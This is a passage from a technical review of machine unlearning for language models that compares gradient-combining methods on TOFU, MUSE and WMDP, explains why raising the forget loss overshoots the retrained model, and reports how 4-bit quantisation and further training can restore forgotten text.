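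In the BLUR comparison, NGDiff kept 76 per cent of the original retain score and GradDiff kept 41 per cent. Bu and colleagues found a similar advantage with the same model and data, where NGDiff kept 86 per cent and equal-weight GradDiff kept 43 per cent. Neither result shows that NGDiff would still do better after a full search over GradDiff's weight and learning rate.

Some of the other baselines would be difficult to replicate. For the TOFU experiments, SimNPO's retain weight is 2.5 in the text of the BLUR paper but 0.15 in the table of settings. SimNPO's margin also differs between the two, at 0.125 in one and 2.0 in the other.

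### SAGO's comparison with GRU and BLUR

The SAGO paper compares several conflict-reducing methods on WMDP with Zephyr-7B. Each pair of numbers shows accuracy on the hazardous questions (lower is better), followed by accuracy on MMLU.

| Method | Losses | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | NPO and retain loss | 26.2 / 42.1 | 25.2 / 55.6 |
| BLUR | RMU | 27.6 / 53.5 | 25.6 / 55.6 |
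| PCGrad, whole model | GradDiff | 24.8 / 51.0 | 28.1 / 58.1 |
| PCGrad, by module | GradDiff | 24.5 / 53.0 | 27.0 / 58.5 |
| SAGO | GradDiff | 26.0 / 54.1 | 26.2 / 59.7 |

The first two rows differ from the others in their losses as well as in how they combine the gradients. The paper used the best variants of GRU and BLUR from their original papers. This is reasonable for choosing a complete method, but it does not isolate the effect of projection. The last three rows use the same losses, so they are easier to interpret.

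Other results in the paper allow a fairer comparison between GRU and PCGrad. When both used NPO with a retain loss on the biology questions, MMLU accuracy was 42.1 per cent with GRU and 55.4 per cent with PCGrad. But GRU also forgot more, with accuracy on the biology questions falling to 26.2 per cent, compared with 32.9 per cent for PCGrad. It is therefore unclear how much of PCGrad's better retention would remain if both methods forgot equally.

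BLUR did much better in its original paper than in the SAGO comparison. Reisizadeh and colleagues, who introduced it, reported an MMLU accuracy of 57.0 per cent for BLUR with RMU, a loss of 1.1 points. In the SAGO comparison, BLUR lost 6.3 points on biology and 4.2 on cybersecurity. RMU alone also scored low on biology in the SAGO experiments, at 50.1 per cent, while Li and colleagues and Reisizadeh and colleagues both reported about 57. Different settings for RMU may therefore explain much of BLUR's poor result there.

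The two papers report different starting accuracies for Zephyr-7B, 58.1 and 59.8 per cent. This 1.7-point difference is larger than SAGO's gain of 0.4 to 1.2 points over PCGrad. A difference in test procedure should affect every row of one table equally, so SAGO's gain could still be real. But such a difference makes small gaps between results from different papers impossible to interpret.

The SAGO paper tries to compare methods fairly by first adjusting the loss weights between 0.1 and 1 to match the amount of forgetting, and then comparing retention. Forgetting is hard to match on WMDP because accuracy on its four-choice questions levels off near 25 per cent. A model that has just lost the knowledge can score the same as one that ascent has pushed far beyond that point. GradDiff reached 24.7 per cent on biology, so a smaller forget weight or an earlier stop might have preserved more general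 ability with little change in measured forgetting.

The SAGO experiments don't include NGDiff. BLUR is the only link between them and the NGDiff results, but it used NPO on Llama-2-7B in one set and RMU on Zephyr-7B in the other. The two sets of scores therefore can't be combined to rank NGDiff against PCGrad or SAGO.

### What happens when every method is tuned

The usual equal weighting may substantially disadvantage a baseline. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) tuned the weight extensively on TOFU and recommends $\lambda = 2$ for GradDiff, $\lambda = 10$ for ascent with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, and $\lambda = 20$ for NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran NPO with $\lambda = 1$. The best value depends on the model and on NPO's $\beta$, so 20 may not have been right for their experiments, but 1 was not obviously a fair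 choice either.

The same work compares methods at equal retention, using the mixing procedure that Wang and colleagues used for GRU. In their tests, GRU improved both NPO and gradient ascent at every level of retention. These results are better evidence for GRU than the ordinary tables in its paper, but they do not separate the effect of the projection from the effects of GRU's other components.

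Learning rates need similar care. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that all its baselines either forgot too little or collapsed unless the rate suited the particular model and forget set. It tuned each one separately, looking for the lowest ROUGE-1 score on the forget set that still left a score of about 0.8 on the retain set. (ROUGE-1 counts the individual words that two texts share.)

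*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tests nine unlearning methods on models that handle both images and text. It finds that methods work well in different ranges of settings, so which of two methods looks better can depend on the shared configuration chosen. Many untuned runs lowered performance on the forget and retain questions by similar amounts. After a separate search for each method, the best ones forgot much more selectively. The paper suggests that this sensitivity arises partly because images make unlearning harder, so it may be smaller for text alone.

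A thorough search for settings can be expensive even when training is cheap. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tunes every method with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next settings. A single final evaluation costs about 180 dollars because another language model judges the answers, so the search uses a cheaper score. This could favour methods that happen to do well on the cheaper score, but no method is tuned directly on the final one.

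### Benchmarks and rankings

*OpenUnlearning*, written by people who did not propose any of the gradient-combining methods, ranks eight methods on ten measures. SimNPO comes first overall, but GradDiff comes first if only memorisation and utility count. This is encouraging for GradDiff's plain weighted sum, though a developer who has to delete personal data can't leave privacy out of the ranking.

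The software supports nine methods, but NGDiff, PCGrad, GRU and BLUR are not among them, so the ranking does not test them independently. *OpenUnlearning* also points out that TOFU and MUSE implement NPO differently, so baselines with the same name can differ slightly between papers.

The scores are also imperfect. *OpenUnlearning* tests them on 30 models that have learned TOFU's forget set in various forms and 30 that have not. A perfect measure would always score the models with the knowledge higher. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, did so in about 79 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. NGDiff's main results on TOFU and all the knowledge scores on MUSE depend on this kind of overlap, so differences of a few points are weak evidence that one model knows more than another.

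Comparing only one finished model per method can also make the ranking misleading. Suppose one method produces a model with a forget score of 0.1 and a retain score of 0.7, while another produces one with scores of 0.3 and 0.9. The first ranks higher if the forget score has to be below 0.2, and the second ranks higher if the retain score has to be above 0.8. Each method might reach the other's result at different settings, in which case the ranking reflects only where each run stopped.

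*Forget What Comes Next* avoids this by tracing the whole trade-off curve for each method. It ranks the methods by the area under this curve in eight settings, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and its own method, PINT, has the best average rank. PINT reduces the statistical dependence between the model's internal representation of a forget text and the next token, while keeping the representations of retain texts close to the original. The paper also applies PINT to models with 70 billion parameters, well above the usual range.

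PINT combines its two losses in a fixed weighted sum:

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}.$$

PINT ranks first without normalising or projecting the gradients. Its forget loss has a lower bound of zero, reached when the representations give no information about the next tokens. A well-chosen loss may therefore matter more than an elaborate rule for combining gradients. As with the other new methods, the comparison comes from the paper that proposed the method, so PINT's ranking needs independent confirmation.

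The best evidence that normalising helps even when methods are tuned equally is the small MUDMAN experiment described earlier, although it normalised only the forgetting gradient. The best evidence that projection helps is the improvement SAGO showed with the same losses, but those experiments did not tune GradDiff as extensively.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Size and direction are harder to separate than the names suggest. When NGDiff and PCGrad treat the model as a whole, both step along $\nabla f + w\,g_R$, apart from the length of the step. For a negative cosine $-k$, the weights are

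$$w_{\text{NGDiff}} = \rho, \qquad w_{\text{PCGrad}} = 1 + k\rho.$$

The weights are equal when $\rho = 1/(1-k)$, or about 1.67 for a cosine of −0.40. NGDiff gives retention more weight than PCGrad does above that ratio, and less below it. A higher score for either method could simply mean that its average weight happened to be better, so it would not show that the weight needs to respond to the gradients.

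One could test this by running PCGrad on TOFU and recording $w$ at every step, then running GradDiff three times, first with the average of those weights throughout, then with the weights in their original order, and finally with them in random order. All the runs should use the same forget loss and start from the same model. The experimenter should also rescale the steps after Adam has processed them, so that no run gains an advantage by moving the parameters further.

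If the constant weight works as well as PCGrad, careful tuning of GradDiff would be enough. If the constant weight fails but the recorded weights work in their original order, the benefit comes from changing the weight during the run. If PCGrad beats all three, adjusting to the angle in each batch matters. Repeating the procedure with NGDiff would test whether its weights need to depend on the gradient lengths. Adding projection after normalisation would show whether the angle still matters once the lengths are equal.

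SAGO and projection by module need additional controls because they do more than change one overall weight. For projection by module, an experimenter could record a separate weight for each module. For SAGO, the experimenter could replace the parameters it selects with the same number chosen at random. If the random choice worked equally well, SAGO's benefit would come from blocking part of the forgetting gradient rather than from identifying the parameters where the objectives conflict.

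The basic experiment would take little computation. It would test NGDiff and PCGrad, each with its three controls, at three learning rates and with three random seeds, for a total of 72 runs. Yang and colleagues trained and evaluated one GradDiff model with 1 billion parameters on TOFU's 10 per cent split in about 13 minutes. At that speed, the 72 runs would take about 16 hours, plus some extra time for the methods that keep the two gradients separate.

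## Whether raising the loss amounts to forgetting

Even a fair comparison of these methods would not test whether raising the loss amounts to forgetting. Gradient ascent, NGDiff and NPO all make the forget texts less probable, but the standard for unlearning is a model retrained without those texts, which predicts them about as well as other unseen texts of the same kind. Bu and colleagues state the goal as maximising $L_F$, the loss on the forget texts, and set no level at which to stop, so a run that succeeds by this measure can raise the loss well above the retrained model's.

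### Past the retrained model

The MUSE News results of Reisizadeh and colleagues show how far the methods go past the retrained model. The last column below gives the share of pairs in which the membership test scores the forget text as less familiar than an unseen text. It is calculated from the privacy scores and the retrained model's AUC of 0.47.

| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge of the forget set | Privacy leakage | Forget text less familiar |
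|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 0% |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 47% |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 49% |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.3 | 107.9 | 98% |
| SimNPO | 6.7 | 46.2 | 62.6 | 76% |
| NPO | 0.0 | 43.9 | 109.4 | 98% |
| NGDiff | 0.0 | 35.7 | 109.5 | 98% |
| BLUR with NPO | 0.0 | 29.0 | 109.5 | 98% |

The retrained model's score of 20.8 on verbatim memory is the overlap one would expect from any fluent continuation. A score of 0.0 means the output shares practically no words with the true continuation, which is very unlikely if the model is writing ordinary English. Models that score 0.0 presumably produce gibberish or nothing when prompted with the opening of a forget text.

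NPO and NGDiff leave the model with more knowledge of the articles than the retrained model has. After NPO, the model can't continue any of the articles but still scores 43.9 on questions about them, compared with 33.1 for the retrained model. A method can evidently make a text too improbable while removing too few of the facts in it.

Raising the loss too far also reveals which texts were in the forget set. If unseen articles have a loss of about 2.5 and unlearning raises a forget article's loss from 0.2 to 12, an outsider can identify the article by its abnormally high loss almost as easily as they could by its low loss before unlearning.

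A loss of 12 is worse than random guessing, since a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of $\log 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. A broken model could do worse than that on every text by assigning high probability to the wrong tokens, but a model that does so only on the forget texts must have parameters that still distinguish those texts from others. Bu and colleagues draw the loss of random guessing as a line in one of their plots, but their method does not aim for it. It would be too high a target, because the retrained model has learned ordinary English and so predicts the forget texts better than chance.

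The privacy leakage scores on MUSE Books are harder to interpret, because they may only show that the membership test no longer works. All six methods score between −20.6 and −30.3, which would normally mean that the novels are still too detectable as training data. But gradient ascent scores −23.6 even though it destroyed the model, and a test that performed at chance would give this score if the retrained model's AUC were about 0.65.

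TOFU's forget quality can miss this kind of overshoot because it is based on truth ratios, which stay the same if unlearning makes right and wrong answers less probable by the same factor. On the 10 per cent split, BLUR with NPO had an average truth ratio of 0.64 on the forget set, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.63. This good result does not rule out that the exact training answers have become suspiciously improbable. Gradient ascent scored about $10^{-25}$, so its probabilities for right and wrong answers must have differed enormously.

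### A target for the forget loss

One remedy is to give the loss of each forget text $x$ a target $\alpha$ and minimise the squared distance from it:

$$f = \tfrac12\big(L(x) - \alpha\big)^2, \qquad \nabla f = \big(L(x) - \alpha\big)\,\nabla L(x).$$

With $\alpha = 3$, a text whose loss is 0.1 receives an ascent step with weight 2.9. The gradient vanishes when the loss reaches 3. If the loss overshoots to 5, the step reverses and brings it back down. The threshold in SAUL, described earlier, sets a minimum for the average forget loss but no maximum, so it does not correct an overshoot.

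Using the same target loss for every text would leave a detectable trace, because losses on texts a model has never seen vary with their difficulty. In TOFU and MUSE, the base model's loss on each text would be a natural target, because the base model never saw the texts. No such model exists for material learned in pretraining, so the developer would have to estimate the targets, as with SAUL's threshold. Even if the losses matched perfectly, the model might still answer questions about the content, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts the exact wording.

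*Ascent Fails to Forget* treats the lack of a target as a basic flaw of ascent. It also cites earlier evidence that examples unlearn at different rates, so no single stopping time suits them all. In its experiments, some runs of gradient ascent on ten random images came close to the retrained models without breaking the classifier. But finding those runs required trying many settings and comparing the results with retrained models, which a developer would not have. The paper calls this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". TOFU results are biased in the same way when the experimenter chose the settings by forget quality.

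If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, unseen data can supply the target. The paper proves that a retrained model's accuracy on such a set, $\text{Acc}_F$, must be close to its accuracy on test data, $\text{Acc}_T$:

$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_T - \text{Acc}_F| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}.$$

With 400 independent examples, the chance of a gap of at least 10 percentage points is below 0.1 per cent. The proof applies only to scores with fixed limits, so it covers ROUGE-L but not the cross-entropy loss.

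MUSE News may come close to meeting the condition. Its forget set consists of BBC articles much like the unseen ones, and the retrained model's AUC of 0.47 means that its scores on the two sets are hard to tell apart. A developer could therefore measure verbatim memory on unseen articles and stop unlearning at that level, without retraining a model. TOFU removes whole authors, so the 400 questions of its largest forget set cover only 20 independent cases. With $|F| = 20$ and the same gap, the bound is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative. Most real requests also concern a particular person or book, which is far from a random sample.

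### Features that both sets share

The central argument of *Ascent Fails to Forget* concerns logistic regression, with an exponential loss in place of the usual one. The classifier has one weight $w$ for each feature, and a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ pulls every weight towards zero. If a feature always points to the correct label and occurs alone, its weight after training satisfies

$$w e^w = \frac{s}{\lambda},$$

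where $s$ is the share of the training examples that have the feature. After retraining, $s$ is the share in the retain set, $s_R$. Combined descent and ascent, the equivalent of GradDiff, instead leads to

$$s = s_R - s_F,$$

where $s_F$ is the share in the forget set. The two solutions agree only if the feature never occurs in the forget set.

Suppose the forget set contains 100 of 1,000 examples, and $\lambda = 0.02$. One feature occurs in 180 of the 900 retained examples and 9 of the examples in the forget set. A second feature occurs in 9 examples, all in the forget set.

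| Training | Shared feature: $s$ | Shared feature: weight | Forget-only feature: $s$ | Forget-only feature: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.189 | 1.71 | 0.009 | 0.33 |
| Retrained | 0.200 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Descent and ascent | 0.110 | 1.38 | −0.090 | no minimum |

Retraining slightly raises the weight of the shared feature, because the feature is more common among the examples that remain. Descent and ascent together lower it, so this weight moves away from the retrained model from the first step, and stopping early only limits the damage. The weight of the forget-only feature falls to zero, its value in the retrained model, and then keeps falling without limit, so no single stopping point is right for both features.

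Multiplying the ascent term by less than about 0.12 would correct the direction for the shared feature, but only a factor of zero, which means ordinary training on the retain set, leads exactly to the retrained model. The paper adds that for any fixed ratio of the two step sizes, one can construct a forget set on which the method fails.

Further training on the retain set does not always repair the damage either. The paper gives an example with a small nonlinear classifier and four clusters of 5, 4, 1 and 4 points, where the goal is to forget two of the four points in the last cluster. Ascent on these two exactly cancels descent on the other two, so the cluster has no effect on training and the resulting boundary misclassifies it. Retraining on the 12 remaining points gets 11 right, whereas combining descent and ascent gets 10. The worse boundary is a local minimum where further training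 on the retain set can get stuck. Something similar could happen to a language model if the forget and retain sets contain nearly identical sentences.

This result seems to carry over only partly to language models. The positive inner products between $g_F$ and $g_R$ reported earlier suggest that the two sets do share features. However, forgetting in logistic regression comes from the ridge penalty, which pulls a weight to zero once no example supports it. Language models have no comparable force during a short unlearning run. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a weight decay of 0.01, AdamW shrinks an unused weight by only about a ten-thousandth in 1,000 steps. Training on the retain set alone would therefore leave most memorised text in place, so some training against the forget set seems necessary.

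The theory also assumes gradient ascent, so it doesn't directly cover NPO or other losses whose gradient fades. Its experiments compare 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones for each forget set, which would take too much compute for a large language model. Most runs either changed little or broke the classifier. On one forget set, some runs of descent and ascent improved forgetting without breaking the classifier, but they used about a quarter of the compute of full retraining to remove 0.2 per cent of the data. The argument gives a strong reason to expect damage to shared knowledge, but it does not prove that ascent always moves a language model away from the retrained one.

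### Rounding the weights brings text back

A model that matched the retrained one in every test could still change afterwards. Many developers quantise a model before using it, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran unlearning on MUSE News and then rounded the weights to 4 bits. Each cell gives the score before and after rounding.

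| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge of the forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | −99.8 → −99.8 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 0.0 → −2.2 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 87.1 → −99.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 107.2 → −99.8 | 38.6 → 48.2 |

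After rounding to 4 bits, the NPO model was almost identical to the rounded original on all four measures. The forget texts, which had been far too unfamiliar to the model, became as familiar as they were before unlearning. Across methods with a retain term, the models kept on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they should have lost before rounding, and 83 per cent after it. Two other, more advanced ways of rounding to 4 bits gave nearly the same results. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

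Zhang and colleagues blame the small changes that unlearning makes to the weights. Their rounding rule is

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum is over a block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, then $\Delta$ is 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.00625 with 8. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, Adam can move a weight by roughly 0.005 in 500 steps, even if every step goes the same way. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, about 5 per cent of them would cross a boundary with 4 bits and 80 per cent with 8. The rest would return to exactly the values they had in the rounded original.

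A weight close to a boundary needs only a small change to cross it, so Zhang and colleagues are too strict when they write that a change must exceed $\Delta$ to survive. *QUAIL* (2026) states more carefully that a change smaller than $\Delta/2$ has a significant probability of disappearing.

The benchmarks use low learning rates because higher ones damage the model. MUSE uses $10^{-5}$ and TOFU goes as low as $5 \times 10^{-7}$, whereas the original training of Llama-3-8B peaked at $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Retain terms further limit how much unlearning changes the model. The settings that protect a model's other abilities therefore also tend to make its forgetting fragile.

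But this can't be the whole explanation. In the example above, the few weights that cross a boundary move by 0.1, twenty times as far as before rounding, so the average change is still 0.005, though much noisier. If the effects of small changes just added up, much of the forgetting should survive rounding. Perhaps the forgetting depends on a precise combination of changes that the noise destroys, while the original knowledge is more robust.

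### Larger changes and other replies

Zhang and colleagues propose raising the learning rate to between $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$, but only for the parts of the network with the largest forgetting gradients. On MUSE Books, NPO with a retain loss had a verbatim memory score of 3.2, which rose to 66.0 after rounding. With their method, it was 0.0 both before and after rounding. Their method also lowered the retain-set score, measured before rounding, from 57.0 to 46.1. For GradDiff, the retain-set score improved slightly, but scores on two general tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge fell to nearly zero. Testing on the retain set alone would have missed this damage.

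In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) argue that LoRA allows higher learning rates with less damage. They trained the low-rank additions at rates of $10^{-4}$ or more and merged them into the weights before rounding. On Books, with NPO and a retain loss, the LoRA model scored 58.1 on the retain set after rounding to 4 bits, compared with 50.2 for the model with all its weights trained.

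But Abitante and colleagues' own baselines hardly show the problem that LoRA is supposed to solve. When they trained all the weights, rounding to 4 bits mostly lowered verbatim memory or left it unchanged. GradDiff on Books scored 0.0 before and after rounding, whereas Zhang and colleagues had seen a rise to 17.9. On News, GradDiff had lowered verbatim memory only from 56.9 to 52.2, so there was little to recover. Abitante and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as consistent with rounding erasing small changes. They tried retain weights of up to 300, so some of their baselines may have favored retention too strongly to forget much.

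*KUDA* (2026), whose method changes a model's internal representations, also reports that forgetting largely survived rounding on MUSE and WMDP, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. Rounding can therefore undo forgetting but does not always do so, and developers should test a model in the form people will use.

### Which optimisers make forgetting last

The choice of optimiser also affects how durable forgetting is. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran NPO on both parts of MUSE with several optimisers and then rounded the models to 4 bits. Before rounding, Sophia, ordinary Adam and a version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each update performed about equally well. After rounding, the model trained with the sign-based version recovered the least of the forgotten text, and the one trained with Sophia recovered the most. The extra curvature information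 Sophia uses therefore seems to make forgetting less durable.

Lang and colleagues suggest that compressing the updates makes the model tolerate small changes to its weights. A simpler explanation may be that the weights move further and cross more rounding boundaries. The sign-based version moves every weight by the full learning rate at each step, whereas ordinary Adam takes shorter steps when the gradient for a weight is small or keeps changing sign. Comparing models at the same distance from the original would separate the two explanations.

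They also tested zeroth-order optimisation, which uses no backward pass. It moves the parameters a short distance $\mu$ each way along a random direction $v$ and estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{f(\theta + \mu v) - f(\theta - \mu v)}{2\mu}\,v,$$

averaged over several directions. On average, this is the gradient of a smoothed loss, the mean of $f$ over nearby parameters. A model that minimises the smoothed loss should still forget after small shifts in its weights.

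On MUSE Books, with both GradDiff and NPO, models trained this way forgot less at first and kept the least knowledge of the retain set, but they recovered far less of the forgotten text after rounding. Scores did not stay steady when their parameters were mixed in varying proportions with those of a model trained with Adam, so the two optimisers seem to end in different regions of parameter space.

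Lang and colleagues then alternated blocks of Adam steps with blocks of zeroth-order steps, always ending with a zeroth-order block. Models trained this way forgot at least as well as those trained with Adam before rounding, and held up better after it. The hybrid also did better than sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model to withstand the most harmful small change to its weights.

Later training can also bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. Zeroth-order and hybrid optimisation also made forgetting more durable against such training, while the sign-based methods helped only occasionally. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports a similar benefit from sharpness-aware minimisation. Durability therefore depends on more than the size of the changes, and a method that ranks first immediately after unlearning may not do so after further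 training.

### When suppression is enough

A defender of ascent can reply that some uses do not require a model that resembles the retrained one. If the aim is to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, it hardly matters whether a membership test can show that the model once read certain biology papers. WMDP reflects this view, since success there requires only that accuracy fall to about 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Overshoot would matter only in the unusual case that accuracy fell far below that rate, because a user could then learn something from the options the model avoids.

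The reply is strongest when the developer keeps the weights private and returns only text. Outsiders then can't quantise or retrain the model, and they lack the token probabilities that tests such as Min-K% Prob need. But such a developer may not need unlearning at all. Lang and colleagues list methods that leave the weights unchanged and add instructions to the prompt or intervene during generation. Zhang and colleagues object that these methods can require the developer to keep the sensitive data, which would defeat the purpose of a deletion request.

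If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove such a filter, so changing the weights has a clear advantage. But anyone can also round the published weights to 4 bits, often just to run the model on a cheaper computer. Suppression can be enough for a published model only if it survives this rounding.

The reply does not work for personal data. Someone who asks a clinic's chatbot to forget their records may care as much about hiding that they were a patient as about hiding the details of their treatment. An abnormally high loss on those records could reveal that they were a patient, even if the model never repeats any of the text.
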